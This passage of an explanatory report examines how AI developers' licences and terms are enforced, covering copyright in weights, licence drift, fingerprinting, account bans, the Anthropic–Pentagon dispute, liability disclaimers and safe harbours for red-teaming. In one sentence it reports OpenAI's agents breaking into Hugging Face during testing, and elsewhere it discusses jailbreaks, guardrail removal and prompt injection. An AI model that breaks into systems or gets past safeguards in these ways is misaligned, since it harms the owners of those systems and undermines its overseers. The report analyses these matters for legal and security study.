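- **The weights are a compilation of the training data.** The United States protects a collection only if somebody selected or arranged it creatively, and taking everything available on the web isn't creative. Careful filtering might be, but the resulting right would cover little.
- **The user needs the developer's software to run the weights.** Copyright probably does protect that software, but it is usually simple, and users can run the same weights with a different program.
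- **The model contains text that the developer owns.** A developer could train a model to memorise its own writing and claim the copy inside. It would then be agreeing with the authors and artists who sue AI companies for keeping copies of their work in models.

Two European rulings address whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain for training on its pictures, and Stability largely won, according to SiliconANGLE's *UK court mostly sides with Stability AI in AI copyright lawsuit* (2025). ITLawCo's legal commentary *Getty v Stability* reports that the court did not treat the model's weights as stored copies. In July 2026, however, a Munich court ruled that a model on German servers infringes copyright if it has memorised protected songs, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright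 win in Germany*.

Both cases were about other people's rights in the training data, so neither settles whether a developer owns its weights. A developer that had planted its own text in a model might do better in a Munich court than in a London one. The European Union also has a separate right in databases, which the United States lacks. But Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who raise doubts about weights under Canadian and EU copyright law similar to those under US law.

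### Contracts without copyright

A developer without copyright can still sue for breach of contract if the user agreed to the terms. American courts generally enforce terms that a user clicked to accept, but not terms that are only posted on a website. Meta and Stability AI require a click before anyone downloads a model from their official pages, but other people often repost models on pages that require no agreement.

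Federal copyright law may also override the contract, which lawyers call pre-emption. In the United States, state law governs contracts, and a state-law claim fails if it amounts to a copyright claim. Pre-emption can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect, because otherwise a company could use a contract to restrict what Congress left free for everyone.

American courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract. In 1996 the federal appeals court in Chicago held that a contract differs from copyright because it binds only the people who agree to it, and many courts have followed that decision. The appeals court in New York is more willing to block contract claims on this ground. In 2022 it rejected a claim against Google by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it argued that Google had broken its terms of use by copying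 the transcriptions. The court treated this as an attempt to control copying, which copyright law governs.

In 2024, William Alsup, a federal judge in California, applied a broader test in a lawsuit that the social network X had brought against Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts. He asked whether X's terms interfered with what Congress wanted copyright law to achieve, and ruled that X was trying to create a private copyright system for posts its users owned.

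Henderson and Lemley expect terms that ban using outputs to train a competing model to be the least likely to hold up in court, because they closely resemble the terms that failed in the Genius case. Responsible-use terms have a better chance. Suppose a group uses ChatGPT to write replies to real people for a disinformation campaign, and OpenAI sues. The group copied text that OpenAI doesn't own, which helps its defence. But OpenAI could argue that it objects to the deception and the damage to its business, which have little to do with copying. Specific responsible-use terms may survive, although Judge Alsup's approach could threaten even these. Courts are likely to give more scrutiny to vague clauses, which users also find hard to follow.

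A developer that wins in court may not gain much, because contract damages usually compensate the person who sues for their own loss. If someone uses a free model to defraud a pensioner, the pensioner loses money, but the developer has no loss that it can easily put a figure on.

### Laws on circumvention and hacking

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, one of two American statutes that might seem to fill the gap, gives little help with open weights. It forbids people to break technical locks on copyrighted works, but open weights have no lock and may have no copyright. Some researchers feared it might apply to jailbreaks, but in 2024 the Copyright Office took the position that bypassing a model's guardrails, or retraining the model in a way that avoids them, isn't circumvention under the Act.

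The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids unauthorised access to computers. Courts once applied it to people who had only broken a website's rules, but the Supreme Court narrowed it in Van Buren v. United States (2021), so someone with permission to use a system no longer commits this offence just by using it for a forbidden purpose. Henderson and Lemley conclude that removing a filter from a downloaded image model isn't hacking, since the developer had already handed over the whole model. Other scholars argue that the user gains access to a part of the model that the guardrail had closed off, which Henderson and Lemley consider a stretch. If Henderson and Lemley are right, a jailbreak can be an attack in NIST's classification and a breach of the developer's security policy without being a computer crime.

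### Enforcement without a judge

A company that hosts its own model can enforce its terms without relying on this law, because it controls the servers and can close a user's account if it discovers a breach. In 2024, for example, OpenAI banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, then a candidate for US president.

Users can open new accounts, though. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaking Anthropic's terms by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. The accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, an average of roughly 670 each, so closing any one would have made little difference. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three American companies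 were sharing information to detect such copying. Their cooperation fits Henderson and Lemley's prediction that developers would enforce terms that protect their business long before terms that protect the public.

A developer that releases a model's weights openly cannot enforce its licence by closing a user's account. In 2025 Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had asked a court to enforce its responsible-use terms, although good test cases existed. For example, almost all of Stable Diffusion's licences have terms that would forbid making sexual images of real people without their consent, and many people have used the models to do this. San Francisco's city attorney sued website owners over such images in 2024, but under California's law on business practices rather than a licence.

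Supporters of RAIL value licences for their effect on norms as well as their force in court. Contractor and colleagues point out that large organisations have lawyers check a licence before engineers may use the software, and expect these organisations to obey the restrictions rather than risk a lawsuit. Henderson and Lemley agree that a company may comply to avoid a case it would probably win. They also cite research in which people felt they should keep to legally unenforceable contracts.

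This is a real benefit, but it comes mainly from people who were already fairly careful, such as a bank's legal department, which will probably read the licence. A fraudster probably won't, so a licence may reduce careless misuse but do little against deliberate adversaries, who matter most in security. Contractor and colleagues acknowledge that a volunteer developer could hardly sue a large corporation, and that unenforced licences could make empty ethical promises more common. They suggest that developers publish lists of violations and that lawyers work for developers without charge.

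### California's required licence terms

California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), in effect since 2 August 2026, covers generative AI systems that are open to the public in California and have more than a million monthly users. Developers must embed a hidden record in each image, video or audio file the system generates, identifying the company, the system and the time of creation. A developer that licenses its system must require licensees by contract to keep this function working, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), state senators were considering a bill in August that would shorten this deadline to 72 hours and remove the million-user threshold.

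Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will achieve much, because licensees have little reason to obey a term that no court would enforce. The doubt is partly justified. Revoking a licence doesn't delete a downloaded file, and the 96 hours start only when the developer finds out, so a developer that never checks may never have to act.

But the Act doesn't rely only on contract law. It requires the licensee to stop using the system once the developer revokes the licence, and the state's attorney general can ask a court to make them stop. A developer that fails to revoke in time faces a penalty of $5,000 for each violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a 30-day delay could cost $150,000. From January 2027, websites that offer models for download may not knowingly offer one that doesn't add the hidden record. That rule applies even to a copy whose licence somebody has removed.

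Henderson and Lemley want legislatures to decide which uses of AI to forbid, and provisions like these come closer to that. Voters have some say over a statute, while a company writes its terms alone and may use them to keep out competitors. However, the US constitution prevents the government from banning some hate speech and disinformation that a private contract could forbid. This matters little for many of the worst uses, because fraud, defamation and images of child sexual abuse are already illegal.

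### One model and three users

Suppose a developer gives the weights of an image model to anyone who fills in a form and accepts a RAIL. One clause forbids altering a person's likeness to damage their reputation. Alice accepts the licence, downloads the model and gives Bob a copy without the licence text. Eve breaks into Alice's computer and copies the weights. Each of them uses the model to make and publish a fake photograph of a local politician taking a bribe. The table applies American law as Henderson and Lemley describe it.

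| User | Contract with the developer | Copyright, if it protects the weights | Law that applies without a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes, and she has broken it twice | Infringement, if the terms she broke are conditions | Defamation |
| Bob | None | Infringement, because he has no permission to copy | Defamation |
| Eve | None | Infringement, because she has no permission to copy | Defamation and computer crime |

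The developer's best case is against Alice, who clicked to accept the terms and broke both the clause on likenesses and the pass-on clause. She can argue that federal law overrides the contract, and this argument is more likely to succeed in New York than in Chicago. If she loses, the court may order her to stop, but the developer will have trouble proving that it suffered any damage.

Whether Bob is bound by the restrictions depends almost entirely on whether copyright protects the weights. If it does, he needs the developer's permission whatever Alice told him, and he can get it only by accepting the restrictions. If it doesn't, he isn't bound, because he has promised the developer nothing, and the developer can sue only Alice, for leaving out the licence. The pass-on clause is meant to bind people like Bob, but without copyright it fails as soon as one person passes on the weights without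 the licence.

Eve committed a crime when she broke into Alice's computer, and it would have been a crime even if the model had no licence. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers the break-in but not the fake photograph. A claim for theft of trade secrets would probably fail, because the developer let every licensee pass the weights on and so didn't keep them secret.

The politician can sue Alice, Bob and Eve for defamation without knowing how any of them got the model.

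## What happens to licence restrictions after release

If Alice gives Bob a model without its licence, Bob may never learn that the developer forbade some uses. Researchers use the term "licence drift" for the loss or replacement of licence terms as models and data pass from one developer to the next. Several teams have measured it on Hugging Face and on GitHub, where developers share application code. Use restrictions are fairly common on models but very rare on the applications that use them. Compliance with the restrictions is much harder to measure, because the developer of an open-weight model usually can't see what anyone does with it.

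### How many models have use restrictions

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 650,000 of 1.7 million models on Hugging Face had a licence. Of the licensed models, 12.1% had a licence that restricts use, such as a RAIL, and 61.5% a common open-source licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0.

McDuff and colleagues describe a growing adoption of use-restricting licences, but only the number of models with such licences has grown, not their share. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) found that 41,700 of 174,163 licensed models, or about 24%, had a RAIL in January 2024. The later figure of 12.1% is about 79,000 models, nearly double the number but half the share. The comparison is rough because the earlier count put the Llama 2 licence in a separate category. The share may have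 fallen partly because popular model families such as Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi were released under open-source licences.

These counts treat a student's experiment the same as a model with millions of users. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers only the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. The researchers found an acceptable use policy for 21.2% of them and a permissive licence for 61.4%. Nearly a fifth of the 500 were Qwen models. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the models' pages nor their licences mention it, so someone who downloads a Qwen model under Apache 2.0 may not know that the policy exists. Even if they do, Chae and colleagues argue that the broad permission in Apache 2.0 leaves no room for such limits.

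The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, tried to combine an open licence with restrictions on use. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), they released the weights under Apache 2.0, but people who download them from Hugging Face must first agree to an acceptable use policy, and the site records their agreement. This gives the developers better evidence of a contract with the first user. But Apache 2.0 lets that user pass copies to others, who are not shown the form.

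Some developers care enough about restrictions to write their own. Between March 2024 and May 2025, people made 308 licences with an online generator that McDuff and colleagues ran. Each licence has ten compulsory clauses, and users can add up to 15 more. Clauses about disinformation were among the most popular, but few users chose those about warfare, injury or death.

### Drift from one model to the next

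Many developers start from an existing model and train it further. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used data on 1.86 million models to draw family trees, then compared the licence label of each "child" model with that of its "parent". The labels differed in about 48,000 of 320,065 pairs (14.98%).

Most licence changes ran in the same direction. Laufer and colleagues ranked the 20 most common licences so that as many changes as possible went from a higher licence to a lower one, and 84% of the changes fitted the ranking. Google's Gemma licence ranked first, followed by two of the Llama licences. Anyone who passes on a Gemma model must include a copy of Google's agreement, which lists forbidden uses. Children of Gemma models that had a different licence most often had Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts use.

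The ranking has exceptions. One general RAIL label comes below Apache 2.0, so some developers may be adding restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure toward openness outweighs the fear of a lawsuit. Habit could also explain much of the shift toward open licences, since a developer who has always chosen MIT may choose it again without checking the parent model's licence.

### Drift from models to applications

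Restrictions mostly disappear at the next step, when a programmer builds an application that uses the model. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, searched GitHub for Python code that mentioned any of 9,112 popular models. They analysed the code to confirm that it loaded a model and didn't just name one in a comment, then compared the licences of the remaining 136,375 projects with those of the models.

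By one study's rules, 35.5% of the links between a model and a project broke the terms of the model's licence. In 85% of these cases, the model had an AI-specific licence, such as a RAIL or a Llama licence, and the project had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of projects that used a model with an AI-specific licence had such a licence themselves.

A newer audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. AI-specific licences survived 4.2% of the steps from model to application, while permissive licences survived 95.1% of whole chains. StarCoder, a code-writing model in the audit, has a licence that forbids some uses. Of the 321 StarCoder applications with a recognised licence, 314 had dropped the AI-specific one.

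The rise from 0.4% to 4.2% doesn't show that developers have become more careful. The newer audit covers only models whose developers declare their training data, about 7% of the models on Hugging Face, and its survival rates leave out chains with a missing licence. Developers who declare their data may be more or less careful about licences than those who don't.

Developers often neglect permissive licences too. MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost any use, but they require anyone who passes on the work to include the licence text. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 4,077 models with a permissive label and found that 95.8% lacked the full text, compared with only 8.1% of 16,408 similarly labelled applications. They think the design of GitHub and Hugging Face may explain the gap. GitHub users usually add a licence file to each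 project, while Hugging Face treats the licence mainly as a label in the model's description. The missing text creates legal uncertainty for anyone who relies on the label, but it doesn't remove any restrictions on use, because these licences don't contain any.

### Why a lost label is weak evidence of misuse

An application can have a different licence from its model and still comply with the model's licence. Jewitt and colleagues noted in their 2025 audit that AI-specific licences commonly let programmers choose any licence for their own code, provided they include the model's original terms. A project under MIT with a copy of the Llama licence in its files may therefore comply with Meta's terms. An audit that compares categories of licence can wrongly count this as a violation.

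Many of the projects probably don't contain the model. The auditors looked for code that loads a model by its Hugging Face name. When run, such code typically downloads the weights from Hugging Face, where the model's page still shows the original licence. A pass-on clause that binds distributors may not apply to a programmer who only refers to the model. The user may never visit the page, so the restriction can go unread even if nobody has broken the clause.

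The results also depend on how the auditors interpret the licences. In their 2025 audit, Jewitt and colleagues found violations in 35.5% of links under their own rules, but in only 1.1% under rules from an earlier academic study and 3.2% under rules from the European Commission's licensing tool. They argue that the older rules miss the terms in AI-specific licences, which is a good reason to prefer the new ones. But no court has confirmed their reading, and a different view of what a programmer must pass on could change the figure a lot.

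Above all, none of the audits looked at what people did with the applications. A company that uses StarCoder to suggest code to its own programmers could forget the licence, and lose the list of forbidden uses with it, without doing anything on the list. Another company could keep a perfect copy of the licence and still use the model for a forbidden purpose. The audits are good evidence that licences often fail to inform people further down the chain, but they provide almost no evidence about how many of those people cause harm.

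Software can help with the labels. Jewitt and colleagues built LicenseRec, a prototype that compares the licences in a chain and recommends compatible ones. It found a valid licence for the application in 86.4% of the conflicts between application and model licences. Detecting a forbidden use is much harder. McDuff and colleagues point out that a program that scans code may find that an application uses a restricted model, but not what people use the application for. They call tools for tracking compliance with these licences "severely lacking". Their proposals include a public forum for complaints.

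### Military research with Llama

Developers do sometimes learn of a forbidden use, as Meta did with Llama. In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool they had built from an early version of Llama. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported that two of the three institutions behind it belonged to the Chinese army's leading research body. The researchers had trained the model to answer military questions and hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions.

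Meta's terms prohibited military use, warfare and espionage. A Meta director told Pomfret and Pang that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised, but because the model was public, Meta had few ways to enforce the ban.

The harm from ChatBIT is uncertain. Pomfret and Pang could not confirm its abilities, and the paper didn't specify whether anyone had put it into service. Its creators used only 100,000 military dialogues, which a Meta vice president called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the data used to train most such models. Meta had an interest in playing the case down, but its point about the data is fair. The case is stronger evidence about how well licence restrictions can be enforced than about how dangerous the model was. It came to light because the researchers published a paper, which a team trying to keep a weapon secret would not have done.

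Days after the report, Meta opened Llama to US national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Deccan Herald's *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes* describes this as an exception to Meta's acceptable use policy. Meyer (2024) remarked in *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* that Meta was now letting American contractors do roughly what the Chinese researchers had done without permission. If the contractors had been waiting for that permission, the ban affected them more than it affected the Chinese army. This fits the view that licences mainly influence people who were already fairly careful.

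In 2025, RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, still described enforcing the military ban as a challenge. Meta asks people to report violations of its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* by email, so it depends partly on outsiders to notice them.

### Tracing a model to its source

A developer who suspects that someone is secretly using its model needs a way to recognise the model. One option is a watermark, a hidden signal built into the model's weights or behaviour. The developer has to add it before release, so it can't help with models that are already public. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) warns that watermarking may worsen the model's performance.

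The other option is a fingerprint, which relies on traits the model already has. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) computes one from numerical patterns in part of the weights. Other methods examine the model's internal activity as it runs, or send it questions and compare the answers. If the suspect model's weights are private, the developer can usually only send questions, and it can't send them to a tool on a closed military network.

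A useful fingerprint must still identify a model after it has been changed, without matching unrelated models. Heavy retraining or removing parts of the network can substantially alter fingerprints based on weights. *SELF* (2025) adds that some methods that examine a model's internals wrongly match many unrelated models. Even a test that wrongly matched only 1% of unrelated models would give a developer about 17,000 false matches if run on all 1.7 million models in the McDuff count.

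*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method with statistical guarantees about error. Most earlier methods rely on experimentally chosen thresholds or on classifiers, or pick the closest match. A developer accusing someone of a licence violation would have a stronger case with a known error rate than with a resemblance score.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to identify a model from its internal patterns when it refuses harmful requests. The fingerprint identified 76 adapted models with high accuracy and survived further training and merging with other models. But it is vulnerable to changes that break the model's guardrails. Someone who wants a model for a forbidden purpose has good reason to make such changes, so the fingerprint may fail when the developer most needs it.

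Even a perfect fingerprint would show only which model someone used. In the case of ChatBIT, the researchers had already named Llama in their paper, so Meta needed a way to stop them from using the model rather than a way to identify it.

### Closing accounts and choosing customers

Licence drift matters less for hosted models. Jewitt and colleagues' 2025 audit found that 81.5% of projects using a proprietary hosted model had a permissive licence. That licence covers the project's code, but the program still needs an account with the model's provider, and the provider can close that account.

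Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. It could count the accounts and messages it attributed to them because users reach its models through a service it controls. Meta could not have produced such figures for Llama, because users can download the model and run it on their own computers.

By the time Anthropic published its accusation, the accounts had already received the answers. Closing an account stops further requests, but whoever collected the earlier answers still has them. If a rival trains on those answers and releases a new open-weight model, the model's licence need not mention where the answers came from. Chae and colleagues note that developers rarely disclose such influences in a standard way. Anthropic's terms gave it a clear reason to shut out the accounts, and doing so probably made further copying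 slower and more expensive. The terms did not prevent large-scale copying, and a court might not enforce them.

A company can also decide whom to serve before anyone has broken a rule. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure how much better the model was at finding flaws.

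This kind of restriction shrinks the class of attackers in the formal security claim. A criminal without an account can't send the model a prompt unless they break into a customer's system or steal the weights. This is much stronger protection than having every user promise to follow the terms. But a software maker outside the programme could not use the model to look for flaws in its own products. The selected organisations also still had to be trustworthy, because a dishonest employee at one of them could have misused the model.

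Anthropic's next release, Claude Fable 5, was a model of the same class, but Anthropic launched it in June for general use rather than only for chosen customers. It added safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. These safeguards have to recognise a dangerous request from its content, which is harder than checking whether a customer is on a list.

### Anthropic and the US military

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, openly objected to Anthropic's terms. Anthropic had loosened its rules for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a court opinion. In January the department's head, Pete Hegseth, told his staff to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts.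 On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused.

In March Hegseth declared that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Hegseth used two laws to designate the company a risk. Anthropic says the March designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, Reuters reports.

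The courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations as retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, calling it "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that barred military contractors from doing business with the company. But the department could still stop buying Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a customer may reject a supplier's terms, but the government may not use its other powers to punish the supplier for insisting on them.

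In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

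The department would hardly have demanded that Anthropic remove its terms if it had felt free to ignore them. The Chinese researchers who used Llama had no reason to negotiate with Meta, since they already had the weights. Anthropic refused to allow the uses it had ruled out, but its terms covered only Claude. The department can still look for a supplier that accepts "any lawful use", so the terms may have changed which model it uses for surveillance or weapons without preventing either.

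The majority in Washington also treated the restrictions as a danger to the customer, raising the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. In security terms, this is a worry about availability. A supplier that can refuse requests or close accounts can enforce its terms, but its customers then depend on a service that it can stop. An army could avoid this dependence by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

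## Disclaimers, limits on testing, and liability

The terms that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon limit what customers may do with Claude. Developers' terms also limit what customers can claim if a model fails, and some forbid tests that might reveal the flaws behind such failures. Ross Anderson found that banks grew careless in countries where customers bore the cost of fraud. AI developers could grow careless too if their users bear the losses from insecure systems, unless the law holds developers responsible regardless of their terms.

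### "As is" clauses, caps and indemnities

Suppose Alice pays $20 a month for her email assistant, and it sends a confidential file to Eve. Under an "as is" clause, the developer promises nothing about the product's quality, so Alice can't argue that she paid for a secure assistant and didn't get one. Under many terms, the user also accepts the risk. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) quotes Anthropic's terms for Claude: "Your use of the services and materials is solely at your own risk."

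A liability cap limits how much a user can recover. Adobe's terms for its image generator, Firefly, capped damages at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous three months, whichever was greater. Under the same cap, Alice could recover at most $100, even if the leak cost her $50,000. Terms often also exclude indirect losses, such as a contract that Alice lost because of the leak.

An indemnity is a promise by the user to cover the developer's losses from other people's claims. In an example from Newman and Sawicki, a copyright owner wins $300,000 from a developer over ten images that a user generated, and the developer demands the full amount from the user. They accept that few companies would want to sue their paying customers. But if the developer went bankrupt, the trustee who collects money for its creditors might have a duty to sue.

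### What the terms of 86 products contain

Newman and Sawicki, both law professors, collected the terms of 86 generative AI products between January and May 2025. They chose the products from a list of the 50 most visited AI websites and a law firm's list of products that interested its clients. At least two research assistants read each set of terms, and the professors settled any disagreements.

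| What the terms do | Share of the 86 products |
|---|---|
| Exclude or limit warranties | 97.7% |
| Exclude some kinds of damages, such as indirect losses | 96.5% |
| Require the user to indemnify the developer | 87.2% |
| Rule out negligence claims | 84.9% |
| Fix or cap the amount of damages | 83.7% |
| Cancel promises made outside the terms | 67.4% |
| Send disputes to private arbitration | 54.7% |
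| Bar class actions | 51.2% |

Seven products had fixed caps on damages, ranging from $50 to $500. Only two developers promised to indemnify users if an output infringed someone's copyright.

The clauses have more effect together. If a flaw costs each of a million users $40, the total harm is $40 million. But hardly anyone will go to arbitration over $40, and a ban on class actions stops the users from suing as a group.

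These figures show how common the clauses are, but not whether the clauses make products less secure. Almost every developer disclaims warranties, so there are few developers without such disclaimers to compare them with. Newman and Sawicki also left out four business products, including IBM Watson, because their customers typically rely on private documents as well as public terms. A bank that negotiates its own contract may get much better protection than Alice.

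American courts enforce many of these clauses, but Newman and Sawicki think it is unclear whether courts would enforce the broadest ones, which disclaim all liability. State law sets some limits. In California, a contract can't excuse fraud or wilful injury, and in 2025 the state's highest court applied that rule to caps on damages too.

Newman and Sawicki doubt that clearer notices would help, citing a study in which only 0.2% of internet users clicked through to a product's terms. They want legislators to void some one-sided clauses, including the broad indemnities, and to consider penalties for companies that keep using void clauses. Since 1872, California has refused to enforce bans on working for a competitor, yet employers kept putting them in contracts, and some workers obeyed them. A bill in the US Senate would void arbitration clauses and class-action bans for one new kind of claim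 about data misuse. Newman and Sawicki point out that a company could still cap the damages at $100, so they want the bill to cover other clauses too.

Developers have reason to limit their liability because a general-purpose model has millions of users, who use it in ways the company hasn't anticipated, and one flaw can harm many of them at once. Without a cap, a user who pays $20 a month could expose the company to a claim for millions, and the company might raise its prices or stop offering a free version. This argument is strongest when the harm depends on a customer's own choices, such as connecting a model to the wrong hospital records, and much weaker when only the developer can find and repair the flaw.

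### Terms that restrict outside testing

Researchers test a guardrail by trying to get past it, and developers' terms often forbid this. OpenAI's terms, for example, bar users from bypassing its safety measures. A researcher who does so could face a lawsuit, but is probably more likely to lose their account and be unable to continue the research.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. A legal safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue these researchers, and a technical safe harbour is a promise not to close their accounts because of their research. A university or another trusted body could vouch for researchers, so that developers don't choose who evaluates them.

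OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta already offered some protection to people who reported security bugs. But Anthropic and Meta reserved the right to decide who had acted in good faith, so a researcher couldn't be sure of protection before starting.

Longpre and a larger group extended the proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They wanted a standard form for reporting flaws, and safe harbours that cover a model's behaviour as well as ordinary software bugs. They also proposed a central body to pass reports to every affected developer, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others.

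The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, adopted part of the idea. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to retaliate against them for their tests or for publishing the results. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data or endanger the public. The company can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and xAI signed the chapter in 2025, while Meta refused to sign the code. The companies set the criteria for choosing evaluators, so a student who tests a chatbot without applying may have no protection under the code.

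In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, published a safe harbour that any organisation can adopt for research on its AI systems. An organisation that adopts it treats good-faith testing as authorised, promises not to sue, and waives terms that would otherwise forbid the research.

Developers keep some limits on testing because a researcher's jailbreak can look exactly like a criminal's, and if anyone could claim to be a researcher, attackers would too. A careless test might also expose other customers' data or slow the service down, and people who want to misuse a jailbreak can do so once it is published. These are good reasons to restrict how researchers test and to give the developer time to repair a flaw before they publish, but they don't justify a ban on testing. A safe harbour doesn't require the developer to switch off any guardrails, so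 it gives an impostor no new abilities, although a technical safe harbour may let the impostor keep an account for longer.

### Liability that a contract can't remove

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) into effect. It will cover products that companies put on the market or into service after that date, according to the European Parliament's summary. Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on the buyer's device or on the developer's servers, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anybody was at fault.

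Under the directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, and it owes just as much if an attacker helped to cause the harm. Courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements when they decide whether a product is defective, so a company that ignores the Cyber Resilience Act may find it harder to defend itself. Warnings alone don't make a defective product safe, so "use at your own risk" would be a poor defence.

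A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers have known about prompt injection since 2022, so this defence looks weak for Alice's assistant. It is harder to say whether the public is entitled to expect an assistant to resist prompt injection when no one knows how to train a model to do so reliably. Designs such as CaMeL could help a claimant, because they show that a developer can block some of the harm outside the model.

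The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property, including the loss of personal files. It doesn't cover property used only for work, data used even partly for work, purely financial harm, privacy breaches or discrimination. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will therefore be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. It also mentions that the bank JPMorgan makes clients bear the losses of its own AI agent.

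Non-commercial open-source software is exempt from the directive, so a volunteer who posts a model online would probably not be liable under it. But a company that builds the model into a product it sells is liable for the model's defects.

The directive would not have helped Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents broke in. It compensates individuals, not companies, and applies only to products on the market or in service, whereas OpenAI was testing experimental models. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that incidents with AI agents, including some during testing, have since revived the debate. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers disagree about whether to bring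 such rules back.

### Ruling out high-risk uses

A list of forbidden uses can help a developer more under the EU AI Act than under the product liability rules. Under Article 25 of the Act, a recruiter who uses a letter-drafting chatbot to rank job applicants takes on the provider's duties. The original developer no longer counts as the system's provider, but normally still has to give the recruiter the information, technical access and assistance needed to comply.

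The developer can avoid this remaining duty by clearly prohibiting changes that would make its system high-risk. The recruiter must then meet accuracy and security requirements for a model they didn't build, without a right to the developer's documents. A recruiter who can't meet these requirements is legally required to stop, which is presumably the purpose of the rule. If the recruiter carries on anyway, they will know less about the system's weaknesses than they would with the documents, and the job applicants' lawyers may too.

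Under the Act, though, a system's intended purpose depends partly on how the developer advertises it, so a company that advertises its chatbot for ranking job applicants would struggle to rely on terms that ban this use. Article 25 will apply from December 2027, like the Act's other rules on high-risk uses such as hiring.

### Public promises under consumer law

About two-thirds of the terms in Newman and Sawicki's sample cancel promises that the developer made elsewhere. If a company promises constant monitoring on its website, such a clause may stop a customer from suing for breach of that promise. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can still act against statements that are likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to them, and it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

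In 2020, for example, the FTC accused the video-call company Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption, which only the people on a call can decrypt, while holding keys that could decrypt its customers' meetings. Zoom settled and agreed to a security programme with outside assessments. The FTC could check the encryption claim because it was precise, whereas a promise only to "take security seriously" would have been much harder to prove false.

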